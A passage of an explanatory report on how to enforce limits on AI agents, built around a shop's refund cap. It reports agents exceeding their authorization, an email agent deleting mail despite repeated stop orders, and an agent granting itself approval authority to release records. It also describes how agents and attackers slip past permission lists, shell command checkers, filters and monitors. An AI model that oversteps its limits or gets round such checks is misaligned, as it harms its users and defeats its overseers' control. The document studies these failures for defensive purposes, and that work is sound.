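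Across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness, Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between how often agents finished the task and how often they overstepped. This is limited evidence, because three of the four models finished about 95% of tasks, which leaves little variation in ability to correlate with anything. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with GLM 5.3 is more informative, since they completed tasks about equally often, yet GLM overstepped far more. Extra reasoning made almost no difference overall, with agents overstepping at a rate of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs when they consulted the user before finishing and 21.6% when they didn't, though the study can't establish that asking was the cause.

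In the forum example, the user never said "don't post", so an agent that posted might have misjudged what the request allowed. The 19.2% is therefore not the rate at which agents disobey explicit rules. The tasks are also based on known failures, which makes them harder than typical work. But the scoring covers only actions listed in advance, so it misses any other kind of overstepping.

### Rules lost when the conversation grows too long

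A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session approaches that limit, the harness usually has a model summarize the work so far, then replaces the older messages with the summary. Engineers call this compaction. If the summary omits a rule that was stated only in those messages, the model continues without that rule.

Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, blamed compaction for an incident she described in February 2026. She had been using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer, to review her email. In posts quoted by Willison (2026), she says she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting mail anyway. Her screenshot shows her ordering it to stop three times in three minutes while it kept running commands. She could not stop it from her phone and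 had to run to her computer.

Yue wrote that the instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction. The test had been going well for weeks, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that she called moving from one inbox to the other a "rookie mistake". The mistake is easy to make because success on a short task provides no evidence about what happens after compaction.

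Windows Central reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that it attempted to delete them. Compaction is Yue's diagnosis, and it doesn't explain why her new orders to stop had no effect. Another user suggested that the agent's configuration files might also have contained a conflicting instruction to be proactive. Yue replied that she had removed every such line she could find, but might have missed something. Afterwards, the agent told her that it had saved a "hard rule" in its memory to get approval first. That rule was still text, and saving it did not remove the agent's ability to delete email.

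Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with a different model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They gave it a similar instruction and a simulated inbox, let the harness compact the conversation into a summary, then told the agent to continue without authorizing any deletions. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction but deleted email in 30 sessions afterward. In 28 of those 30, the summary had omitted the instruction.

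When the researchers restated the instruction immediately after compaction, deletions still occurred in 13 sessions, down from 30. In one example they show, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out. After such a change, the restated rule conflicts with the apparent task.

Whether a rule survives compaction depends on where it is stored, because harnesses commonly keep the system prompt intact and summarize the rest. Chen tested the same rules in different positions. Compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, but it raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user's message and by 45 points when it was in a memory entry. The shop's sentence in the system prompt is therefore fairly safe from this failure, but a limit that a manager types into the chat is not. A rule from a repository file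 is safe only if the harness keeps the file's text or reloads it.

In Chen's tests, violations of rules specific to one organization rose by 50 points after compaction, compared with 6 points for general safety norms such as not disclosing someone's social security number. A model has usually learned those norms in training and can follow them without a reminder, but nothing in its training indicates whether a particular shop refunds up to $100 or $200. Chen's summaries were deliberately short, and longer ones preserved more rules, so the size of these effects would differ in practice.

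Compaction also drops rules when more capable models work on realistic tasks. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied long programming tasks whose opening message contained three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three, and by the tenth about two were missing. In records of real coding sessions, instructions about how to work or what to leave alone disappeared about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can reread its files to recover the goal and see how far it has got, but a prohibition often exists only in the conversation. Task scores barely changed for the models with the largest context windows, so a developer who watches only those scores wouldn't notice that rules had disappeared.

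Developers can largely fix this problem. Chen's harness stored the rules separately and reinserted them after every compaction, which brought violations back to zero in the main tests. Wang and colleagues built a similar tool that preserved over 90% of users' constraints, compared with an average of 17% for the summarizers they tested. These tools restore the rules to the model's input, but they don't guarantee that the model will obey them.

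### Whether better models will be enough

Much of this evidence comes from models that developers have since surpassed, and stronger models may follow written rules more reliably. Haiku's behaviour when it was free to decline supports this, as does the fact that Chen's models did not break the rule when it was in view. Enforcement is also imperfect, because people misconfigure permissions. If a model exceeded the refund limit once in ten million conversations, the shop might reasonably worry more about errors in its payment settings.

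The agents in AuthorizationBench fell far short of that level. They included recent models, and even the best combination exceeded its authorization in about one run in ten. However, Zhang and colleagues did not test the strongest models available. They used Claude Opus 5.5 only to judge the other models' behaviour, so their results can't rule out that the strongest models would do much better.

A better model may also behave differently from one harness to another. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a second study by the OverEager-Gen group, covered 10,000 runs of harmless coding tasks across four harnesses and five models. Agents overstepped in 19.5% of the runs. The choice of harness accounted for 56% of the explained variation in rates, the choice of model for 21%, and the particular pairing of the two for the rest. GLM-5, for example, overstepped in 8.0% of runs in Claude Code and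 57.2% in another harness, OpenHands.

Those exact shares shouldn't carry much weight. OpenHands had the highest rates in SNARE but the lowest in OverEager-Gen, where Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in only 1.1% of its runs. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because SNARE also flagged any unrequested addition or deletion of a file and steered its runs towards scenarios already causing trouble. Even so, a model's record in one harness is weak evidence about its behaviour in another.

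To show with 95% confidence that a model breaks the limit less than once in a million conversations, the shop would need about 3 million test conversations without a violation, compared with 3,000 for a bound of 0.1%. The tests would have to include people trying to get around the limit. The shop would need new evidence whenever it changed the model, and probably after changing the harness or prompt too. A limit in the payment service also needs testing, but changing the model doesn't invalidate the results.

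A perfectly obedient model can also break a rule when it lacks the information needed to follow it. If a customer gets a $60 refund on an order in the morning and opens a new conversation in the afternoon, a model that can't see the first refund could issue another $60. The developers could have the harness add earlier refunds to the prompt, but two conversations running at once would then have the same race condition as Faramesh.

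The shop should still keep the sentence in its prompt so that the model can explain the limit to the customer straight away, instead of promising $150 and then reporting that the payment service rejected it.

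## Filters and audits that come after the fact

If the model ignores the refund rule in its prompt, the shop might hope to catch the mistake with a filter. Developers use "filter" for checks that run at different times, and a check can prevent only what hasn't already happened when it runs.

| Check | What has already happened | What the check can still prevent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Screening a reply before the customer sees it | The model has read the data and written the reply, and any tools it called on the way have run | The customer reading the reply |
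| Removing data after retrieval | The database has handed over records that the customer may not see | The model reading them, if the removal happens before they enter its input |
| Reviewing actions afterwards | The payment service has paid the refund | More refunds of the same kind |

Suppose the agent issues a $150 refund and then writes to the customer to confirm it. A screen on replies can block the confirmation, but the money has already moved. Screening is more useful for the shop's reading restriction, because it can keep another customer's address out of the reply. But the model has still read the address and could put it in an email or a web search, which a screen on chat replies doesn't inspect.

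*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) compares checks made at different times by simulating a purchasing agent that needed approval for orders above €50,000. The agent placed 1,000 orders per run over 50 runs. With only a review afterwards, an average of 26.8 forbidden orders per run went through. An output filter reduced this to 19.4, and a check before each order reduced it to zero. These results mostly follow from the assumptions that the output filter would catch 25% of violations, which accounts for nearly all of its improvement, and that the check before each order would never fail. When that check instead missed 10% of violations and failed to operate 5% of the time, 3.66 forbidden orders per run went through.

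### Screening what the model writes

*Contextual Candour* (2026) tested filters on text that mixed information of different sensitivity. With the disclosure policy in its prompt, Qwen-2.5-14B had a leakage rate of 46.52%. When the same model reread its answers and filtered them under the same policy, leakage fell to 33.81%. With the stronger GPT-5.1 as the filter, it fell to 10.42%, so about a tenth of the protected material still got out, even though no one had adapted their requests to the filter.

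A program that deletes listed phrases is more predictable. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) tested one on messages that agents send each other, and exact-phrase leakage fell to 0 out of 288. A manual check of high-risk messages still found some that conveyed the forbidden information in other words, which deleting listed phrases does not prevent.

### Redacting later or retrieving less

The shop's lookup tool could search all customers' order notes and then drop other people's, or the database could search only the current customer's notes.

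The choice matters because search software ranks records by relevance, and the most relevant record may be one the user has no right to see. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, write the condition for secure retrieval as

{*d* : relevance(*q*, *d*) > θ and *P*(*u*, *d*) = permit}

where *q* is the query, *d* a document, *u* the user, θ a relevance threshold and *P* the access policy. Without the second condition, between 98% and 100% of their test queries retrieved data belonging to another tenant, meaning another organization or department that shares the system. They also assume that the model may leak anything in its input, so the system has to apply the condition before it assembles that input.

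A filter that runs after the search can still keep forbidden items out of the model's input, as long as it runs before the model receives the results. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) reports tests in which searching without regard to permissions put forbidden items into 82% of 100,000 model inputs. Checking permissions before ranking the results put none into 200,000 inputs, and the other permission-aware methods, including a filter applied after the search, put none into a further 180,000.

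The survey *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) seems to contradict this. It cites a study in which fetching text before checking permissions exposed unauthorized text in 86.1% of queries. The results are compatible if that study counted all unauthorized text that reached the retrieval software, even if it never reached the model.

Even when a later filter works, it has two disadvantages. If it ever fails, nothing else keeps the forbidden record from reaching the model, which is why *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates the method "insufficient alone". Forbidden records also take up places in the search results. If the tool fetches the 20 closest notes and all 20 belong to other customers, the filter leaves nothing, even if the customer's own note ranked 21st. The tests in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* didn't run into this problem because they included only eight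 distracting items, too few to fill the 20 places. Arceo and Narsing report that filtered searches miss more relevant documents as the collection grows. Developers can fetch more results to compensate, but then more forbidden records leave the database.

Retrieving only permitted records avoids both problems. The survey cites a test in which access rules inside the database cut leakage between tenants from 0.2% of queries to none in 1,000. Even at the original 0.2% rate, 1,000 queries would produce no leaks about 14% of the time, so the test alone is weak evidence. The design is a better reason for confidence, because a database that applies the rules correctly never returns forbidden rows. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) similarly describes a gate that permits or denies each document before the model reads it. The gate never receives the user's request, so the request's wording cannot affect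 its decision.

These methods depend on accurate permission data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that when access labels are stored with every fragment of text, a policy change may require relabelling all of them. Its worked example filters by label during the search and again afterwards as a backup.

### Labels that nothing enforces

A label on a record has no effect unless some component acts on it. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five systems that store an agent's long-term memory. They loaded each with a revoked policy and its replacement, such as an old rule that let a single reviewer approve a software release and a new rule that forbade it. They then asked an ordinary question and recorded what the system returned and what the agent did.

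Two of the systems returned both the revoked policy and the current one, and ranked the revoked policy above the current one in every scenario. Agents took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. They received the text of each policy but not the mark showing which one had been revoked. Shen and colleagues built a guard that withholds revoked records from the agent. In one system, however, the store contained the mark but the application could not see it, so a filter could not use it.

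Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an assistant that can search a user's work email, had a related fault in early 2026. Organizations could label emails confidential and set a data loss prevention policy to keep Copilot from processing them, but Copilot still summarized labelled emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft confirmed the fault, which it had first detected on January 21. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that a fix was rolling out by February 10.

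Complete mediation requires a control to cover every path to the data, and Microsoft's control did not. The fault broke the promise that the assistant would not process labelled messages, but it doesn't show that employees could read one another's confidential mail, since the affected folders were the users' own.

After the fix, Office365ITPros tested the policy with a labelled email about a fictitious "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference to the project but could not disclose the content. That reply is harmless when users ask about their own email, but a user with no right to know about the project would learn from it that the project existed. A search limited to records the user was permitted to see would not have found the email, so the reply could not have confirmed the project's existence.

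### What a 99% filter misses

Suppose the shop's agent takes 10,000 actions, 1% of them are forbidden, and a filter catches 99% of the forbidden ones. The expected number of misses is

10,000 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.99) = 1

If the filter's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 100 forbidden actions gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If the filter also wrongly flags 1% of the 9,900 permitted actions, staff receive 99 false alarms along with the 99 real ones.

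One miss in 10,000 actions may be acceptable if the miss is a tactless reply. But the estimate assumes that future forbidden actions resemble those used to measure the 99% catch rate, and an attacker has good reason to make them different. Many filters always give the same answer to the same input. An attacker may need hundreds of attempts to find a message that gets past such a filter, but can then send it repeatedly. If all 100 forbidden actions came from that message, the filter would miss all 100 instead of one.

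*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) expresses this as a lower bound. Let α be the share of uses that come from an attacker, σ the probability that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the filter, and λ the minimum cost of such an output. The expected loss per use is then at least ασλ. If one conversation in 1,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds half the time, and each success costs the shop at least $150, the shop loses at least 7.5 cents per conversation on average. Improving the filter's average accuracy lowers this bound only if it also makes the attacker less likely to succeed.

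### Whether a perfect filter is possible

Amer and colleagues also prove when a filter can be perfect, meaning that it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. For a model that could produce any finite text, a perfect filter exists if and only if some algorithm can always decide whether a text breaks the policy. A list of banned phrases meets this condition because a program can search for them.

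A filter may be unable to reliably enforce a policy about what a text would do. Suppose a policy forbids an agent from writing any script that would issue a refund. One script might perform a long calculation and issue a refund only if the calculation finishes. To classify all such scripts correctly, the filter would have to determine whether any given calculation ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that. The filter could block every forbidden script by blocking all scripts, but it would also block many harmless ones.

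The theorem doesn't show how often a real filter fails. It also doesn't strictly apply to a model with a maximum output length, for which a perfect filter exists in principle but may be impractical to build. Filtering can also require too much computation. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) prove that for some models, attackers can easily construct harmful prompts that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones, though they don't prove that every commercial model is among them. They also identify a setting in which filtering outputs is computationally intractable.

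In June 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, announced the broader result that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts". *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) gives the proof, which adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It uses statements of the form "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n*". Only finitely many programs have length *n* or less, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. But for large *n*, no checker can verify it for any of them. If one could, a program shorter than *n* could search for a verified example and print that prompt, which would make the statement false.

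Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from the argument given for it. The argument relies on an unprovable statement about how short a program can produce the prompt, but a filter can block a prompt without settling that question. For example, no prompt evades a filter that rejects everything, though such a filter is useless. The long record of successful attacks on language models is better support for NIST's practical advice, which is that organizations keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

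None of these results rules out enforcing the refund limit. Vassilev counts policy engines and network controls as guardrails, but the result doesn't imply that some prompt can defeat a limit in the payment service, because the service adds up amounts and doesn't interpret the prompt. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can perfectly enforce a rule about a program's actions if the monitor can observe and stop every action, and if an algorithm can decide whether a sequence of actions breaks the rule. The $100 limit meets the second condition, because a program can always determine whether the refunds on an order total more than $100.

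### What later checks are good for

OWASP lists logging, monitoring and rate limits as measures that "will not prevent" damaging actions but can limit the harm. Suppose the payment service allows the agent ten refunds an hour, each on a different order and within the $100 limit, and a manager reviews them hourly. Someone who tricks the agent with invented complaints can then collect at most $1,000 before the manager can intervene. Without the rate limit, the loss would depend on how fast the agent works.

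Auditors can also use logs to discover that an earlier control has failed. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of a junior developer who asks about a project's financial risks and receives text from a restricted salary file. If the system records the user, query and document for each retrieval, an auditor can compare the records with the access list and find the fault. But the auditor has to examine all the relevant records, which Anthropic failed to do when it first searched its test transcripts.

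Besanson's SARC framework uses later checks for restrictions that can tolerate them. It divides constraints into three classes and assigns each to particular points in the agent's loop:

| Class | Example from the simulation | When to check | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard: the agent must never break it | Orders above €50,000 need approval | Before the action, or during it if the action takes time | Block |
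| Soft: breaking it has an acceptable cost | Spending reaches €475,000 within 24 hours | During or after the action | Record it and slow the agent down |
| Escalation: a person must decide | The supplier is new | Before the action if the request shows the need, otherwise after it | Hold for a person |

A check that runs after an action can still affect the agent's next step. In the simulation, slowing the agent after it passed the spending threshold cut breaches from about 937 to 99 per run. Besanson attributes this drop to the slowing rule and expects the rule to help other systems similarly.

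The escalation class needs enough staff. SARC sent about 160 cases per 1,000 orders to a person, which is 16 hours of work at the assumed six minutes each. If the wait for review is longer than the time in which someone can still reverse an action, the review comes too late. SARC therefore refuses a held action when nobody answers in time. Besanson also warns that reviewers who receive too many alerts start approving them without looking.

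### Gradual change within the rules

An agent can change its behaviour a lot without breaking a rule. The shop's agent might begin by refunding one complaint in 20 and end up refunding half of them, always for $95, and the payment service would accept every refund.

Fernandez (2026) argues in *From Admission to Invariants* that enforcement cannot detect such drift, assuming that it judges each action separately against fixed rules. Two histories can both contain no violations even though only one matches the behaviour the owner originally authorized. An observer who has only the record of violations can't tell them apart.

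Fernandez instead proposes saving a snapshot of the agent's early behaviour and scoring later behaviour against it. The score combines the change in the mix of tools, the average riskiness of the tools used and the change in how far the agent delegates work to other agents. In three 300-step simulations, drift began at step 50. The score took 80 more steps to cross its alarm threshold in the simulation where delegation changed, and a little over 200 in the two where the mix of tools changed.

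Enforcement had no violations to record in these simulations, because the rules banned two tools that the simulated agent didn't have and capped delegation at ten levels when the agent never went beyond five. An ordinary anomaly detector, which compares recent behaviour with the agent's own history, finished with a higher score than Fernandez's method in two of the three cases. Fernandez expects such a detector to lose sensitivity as the changed behaviour becomes part of the history, and the detector's score had begun to fall by the end. Fernandez also tested the method in a real agent framework, but with a scripted program instead of a language model choosing the tools. An agent that tried to keep its score low might escape detection.

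The assumption about enforcement is too strong as well. Fernandez says that every practical system known to the author satisfies it, but a payment service that keeps a running total for each order already uses earlier transactions to decide whether to allow a refund. The shop could also enforce a daily cap on the number of refunds. Monitoring is most useful for patterns that nobody thought to forbid. The shop couldn't tell from an alarm whether its agent had become too generous or a supplier had shipped a batch of broken lamps, so someone would still have to read the conversations.

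## Checks in the agent's own tool software

A check built into the harness, a tool or a proxy runs before the action and doesn't depend on what the model decides. It can therefore stop a prohibited $150 refund even when the model ignores the rule in its prompt, whereas an audit would find the refund only afterwards. But the check covers only the calls that pass through it, and it often judges a description of the action, which may differ from what the action does.

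### Permission lists

The simplest check compares each action against a list. With an allowlist, the agent can take only the listed actions, while a denylist blocks the listed actions and permits everything else. If the shop's developers forget to list a tool, an allowlist makes the agent less useful, but under a denylist the agent can still use the tool.

Claude Code combines both kinds. Its allow rules let a tool run without approval, its ask rules require the user to confirm, and its deny rules block the call. The program checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first rule that matches. A narrow allow rule therefore can't make an exception to a broad deny rule.

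In the documentation, Anthropic separates these rules from instructions to the model. Claude Code itself enforces permission rules. Text in the prompt or in CLAUDE.md, Claude Code's file of standing instructions, only influences what the model tries. The main settings compare as follows:

| Setting | Effect on a forbidden call |
| --- | --- |
| Instruction in the prompt or CLAUDE.md | The model is less likely to make the call |
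| Deny rule that names a whole tool | The tool disappears from the model's list, and the model can't call it |
| Deny rule with a text pattern | Claude Code blocks the call if its text matches the pattern |
| Hook | A program written by the developer can block the call |
| Sandbox | Limits on files and network access apply whatever the command's text |

An agent can often start the same program in several ways, and a pattern rule may match only one of them. Anthropic warns that a deny rule for a shell command "isn't a security boundary around the program" and recommends the sandbox for limits that must hold however the command is written. Rashidi cites a study of 1,709 denylists from GitHub that found 69.0% to 98.6% of them fragile, depending on the kind of bypass.

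The refund limit is hard to express as such a rule. Claude Code can match an argument's value only as text with wildcards, so a rule could forbid the amount 150 but can't express "more than 100". Claude Code also skips any rule in a settings file about the arguments of a tool from an MCP server. It reports the skipped rule when an interactive session starts, but an auditor who read only the settings file wouldn't know that the rule has no effect.

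The rules also need protection. When a user approves a shell command and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves an allow rule that applies to later sessions in the same repository. It keeps this rule in a folder that it normally protects from the agent's edits. One mode, meant for isolated environments, skips all permission prompts, including those for writing to that folder. An agent in this mode could change its own permissions, which violates Anderson's requirement that the checker be tamper proof. Companies can disable the mode in managed settings that users can't override.

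A list also has to cover each path to a resource. The University of Vermont points out in a guide to Claude Code that the agent can reach a file through the built-in file tools or through a program it starts from the shell. Different layers govern these two paths, so a control on one doesn't automatically cover the other.

### Hooks

A hook is a program that the harness runs before a tool call. The developer writes it, so it can do things that a pattern can't, such as comparing a refund amount with 100 or looking up earlier refunds on the order.

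In Claude Code, hooks run before the permission rules and can deny a call. A hook can also return "allow", but Anthropic specifies that Claude Code still evaluates the deny and ask rules afterwards. A faulty hook may therefore let through a call it should have stopped, but it can't cancel a deny rule.

A hook inspects the call as the model wrote it. Suppose the shop's refund tool refunds the whole order when the call gives no amount. A hook that looks for amounts above $100 would let such a call through, and the tool would then refund the full $140. The hook's developer has to know how the tool interprets every argument and update the hook when the tool changes.

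### The limit inside the refund tool

The refund tool's own code is better placed, because it determines what request goes to the payment service. To stop two refunds of $60 as well as one of $150, the tool has to keep a running total. If *R* is the total already refunded on the order and *a* is the new amount, the tool should proceed only if

*a* > 0 and *R* + *a* ≤ 100

The first condition stops a negative "refund" from lowering the total and allowing more refunds. The tool also has to check and update *R* in one step, to avoid the race condition in Faramesh. The total has to persist after the conversation ends, and every running copy of the tool has to share it.

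Even a correct total covers only refunds made with this tool. Suppose the shop also gives the agent a tool for goodwill payments, which uses the same payment credential:

| What the agent tries on one order | Tool checks each amount | Tool keeps a running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One refund of $150 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Two refunds of $60 | Both go through | Second one blocked |
| $150 through the goodwill tool | Goes through | Goes through |

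The goodwill tool may have a legitimate purpose and contain no bugs. The restriction fails because the developers gave two tools the authority to pay but put the check in only one of them.

### Rules that the agent can satisfy by itself

In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) found this fault in their own system. They built a monitor for simulated military agents, including one that arranges medical evacuations and handles casualty records. The monitor applies each proposed call to a copy of the simulated world and checks the result against rules about location, timing and content. It allows the real call only if the result is acceptable.

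One rule restricted where casualty records could go. The researchers audited the tools that could put a record somewhere and found three that bypassed this rule: one created records, one copied them and one derived summaries from them. The monitor blocked an attack that opened a channel to a forbidden location while a protected record existed. But an agent could achieve the same result by copying the record there directly, or by opening the channel before creating the record.

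Another rule required the agent to have the authority to approve releases before it could release a record. The agent's tools included the operation that grants this authority, so the agent granted it to itself and then released the record. In the shop, the same fault would arise if refunds above $100 needed a manager's approval and the agent had a tool for recording approvals. The agent could record an approval itself, and the monitor would find it on file and allow the refund.

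Kekatos and colleagues fixed this by recording who granted each authority and accepting only grants from someone other than the agent. They also report that the location rule still blocked the forbidden release after the agent forged its authority, so the forgery may have defeated only one of two checks. For the missed paths, they added a test that uses each tool that can place a record to try to place one somewhere forbidden.

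One paper concludes that complete enforcement is "a property of the tool surface, not of the clause set". This means an engineer can't establish that a restriction holds from the rules alone. The engineer also has to list the agent's tools and determine which can cause the forbidden effect or satisfy a condition in a rule. Adding a tool can break a restriction even if the rule and the check stay the same.

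The study also supports the case for a running total. The researchers compared their monitor with a check that judged each call separately. That check missed six of nine attacks and refused legitimate work in three of nine harmless sequences. The full monitor, under its stricter setting, stopped all nine attacks and refused no harmless sequence. The researchers designed the attacks around their own rules, so these figures don't predict performance against unfamiliar attacks.

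### Proxies

A company can put one check in front of many tools by routing every call through a proxy. Uppala's proxy compared a tool's category with the agent's role, but a proxy can also examine each individual call. AgentCap, a system for MCP tools, issues a separate permission for each approved request (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026, *AGENTCAP*).

The agent's software requests permission from a policy engine before making a tool call. If the policy allows the call, the engine signs a token that names the agent, the session, the action and the resource, and sets an expiry time and a maximum number of calls. A gateway in front of the tools then checks the token and forwards the call. In the sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call.

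AgentCap also checks where important arguments came from. Suppose the agent reads a transaction record in which an attacker has planted an instruction to pay a new account. The payment looks like any other, but the account number appears only in untrusted text, so the policy engine refuses the token. If the user's request also contained that number, the engine could approve the payment.

Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8, and each refusal reduces the score by 30%. Under the default settings, an agent loses permission to make changes after two refusals and all its permissions after three. This limits the repeated attempts that ordinary error messages encourage, although an honest agent that makes a few mistakes could also lose access.

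Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two collections of prompt injection attacks, totaling about 2,000 attacked tasks. None of the attacks succeeded when the agent used GPT-5.4, though they ran each condition only once. Their guarantee assumes that the agent can't get around the gateway and that the policy is correct. For example, if the policy's author marks an attacker's document as a trusted source, the check on arguments will accept the attacker's account number.

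The token's limit also counts calls instead of dollars, so the shop would still have to build a running total into the proxy or the refund tool.

### Tools labelled "read-only"

An MCP server can attach annotations to its tools. These indicate whether a tool only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool interacts with the outside world. A client might let read-only tools run automatically and ask the user to confirm the rest.

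The server's developer writes these annotations, and the protocol does not ensure that they are accurate. The Model Context Protocol specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A Model Context Protocol blog post (2026) gives the example of a server that labels a tool read-only but deletes the user's files anyway. The post describes annotations as hints rather than enforcement, and recommends network controls or sandboxing for anyone who needs a guarantee.

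Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a label that it can't trust. The answer depends on who runs the server. If the shop wrote its own order-lookup server, it has reason to believe the label and can skip the confirmation. But skipping it for a stranger's server lets the stranger decide whether anyone checks the tool. The reference page for MCP's C# development kit, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, advises clients never to base decisions about using a tool on annotations from untrusted servers.

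A missing annotation is safer than a false one because, by default, a tool without annotations counts as able to make destructive changes and contact the outside world. But clients differ in how strictly they apply these defaults, and many servers provide no annotations.

Accurate labels can still support an enforced rule. For example, a client could block every tool that contacts the outside world once the agent has read private data. The client would enforce this rule, but anyone relying on it would also have to trust whoever wrote the labels. A server can also vary its list of tools according to the caller's credentials, for example by offering only lookup tools to an account without permission to make refunds. Unlike a label, this list can reflect a permission that the server checks when a call arrives.

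### What the checker approves and what the shell runs

Coding agents make these checks harder because their most useful tool accepts almost any command. The agent writes a line of text for the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. Before the line runs, a checker in the agent's software interprets it and compares it with the permission rules. If the checker approves the line, the software passes the original text to the shell, which interprets it again. The restriction can fail whenever the two interpretations differ.

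*ParseGap* (Li, 2026) tested the command checkers in eight coding agents: Roo Code, Cline, Continue, OpenCode, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Mistral Vibe and OpenAI's Codex CLI. Li gave each command to the agent's unmodified checker, then ran the same command in an isolated container and recorded which programs started and which files changed. Li counted a violation when the checker allowed a command whose actual effects broke the policy.

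The study, published in November 2026, identified 17 root causes. Two were permissive defaults for running without a user present, and the other 15 were defects in enforcement. Li describes three boundaries where approval and execution can diverge.

The checker can parse input differently from the shell, so that the two place the end of one command and the start of the next at different points. A fault in a widely used parsing library made Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI treat a second command as part of the first one's text, so they never applied their deny rules to the second command.

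A checker can correctly identify which program the shell will run but fail to account for everything that program can do. Some programs for inspecting files can also write files or start other programs when given certain arguments. All eight checkers allowed some commands of this sort, from 9 of 55 for Continue to 47 of 55 for Qwen Code. A better parser wouldn't help, because the checker has already read the command correctly.

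Approving a command can change the limits it runs under. Codex CLI has a read-only sandbox, and when Li ran the 55 commands inside it, none made a lasting change to a file. But if every part of a command matched a user's allow rule, Codex CLI ran the command without the sandbox, even when the user had selected read-only mode. With allow rules for common inspection programs, 39 of the 55 commands met this condition. A user who added those rules to avoid repeated prompts would also have removed the sandbox that made those programs safe to allow.

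In another defect, Qwen Code's checker correctly detected a command nested inside another and returned a decision to ask the user, but a matching allow rule then overrode that decision. In Claude Code, which Li didn't test, an ask rule takes precedence over an allow rule.

The checkers varied widely in strictness. Of 968 adversarial commands, Mistral Vibe allowed 0.9% and Roo Code allowed 45.9%. Stricter checkers also interrupted more legitimate work. Mistral Vibe asked for approval on 17% of a set of harmless read-only commands, and Roo Code on about 2%.

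Li also ran the complete products with two language models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. With restrictions configured, forbidden effects occurred in 32 of 33 trials with GPT-5.6 Luna and 24 of 33 with DeepSeek. In six of DeepSeek's nine other trials, the model declined to make any call, so the checker had nothing to stop. Because the prompts asked for the test commands directly, the results show that the defects exist in the products people use, but not how often an agent would trigger them in ordinary work.

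These defects aren't unusual. Li counted 171 public security advisories about shell approval bypasses between July 2025 and October 2026, 113 of them about OpenClaw. Li reported the new defects to the affected developers on November 22, 2026, and withheld the details needed to exploit the unpatched ones.

### Running only the approved plan

Li's remedy, a program called ShellPlan, removes the second interpretation. It translates a command once into a structured plan that lists each program, its arguments and any input or output files. It checks this plan against the policy, then starts the listed programs itself, without passing any text to a shell. If it can't translate the command, it refuses or asks for approval.

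Li proved that ShellPlan directly starts only programs in the approved plan, apart from a few fixed read-only checks of its own. This addresses parsing, but an early version still allowed 32 of the 55 commands that misused a permitted program. Li therefore specified the permitted arguments for 20 common programs, and ShellPlan rejects any other arguments to them. ShellPlan also never changes the sandbox, so its approval can't remove the sandbox's protection.

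The final version allowed none of 4,174 test commands that would have broken the policy. In a separate experiment with ten language models, none of 90 attacks succeeded with the checker, compared with 62 of 90 without it. Audits of two earlier versions found 33 faults, 14 of them security faults, and the audit of the final version found another unusual case involving a repository's internal files.

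ShellPlan mainly hinders weaker models. The six strongest models completed all 36 standard programming tasks with ShellPlan, as they did without it. The other four completed 18 of 40 tasks, down from 33 without it, because they were worse at finding another way to work after a refusal. Li also replayed recorded sessions from other agents. ShellPlan accepted 75% of read-only steps in one collection and none in another. Every command in the second collection began by changing folders, which ShellPlan doesn't support.

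A plan can be unsafe even when the agent runs it exactly as approved. When Li's policy allowed a program that runs a project's tests, 44 of 398 approved steps had effects outside the policy, all of them from test runs. A test program executes whatever code the project contains. ShellPlan can ensure that the approved test program starts, but that program has no specification, and Li's guarantee doesn't cover its effects.

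### Checking actions inside a running tool

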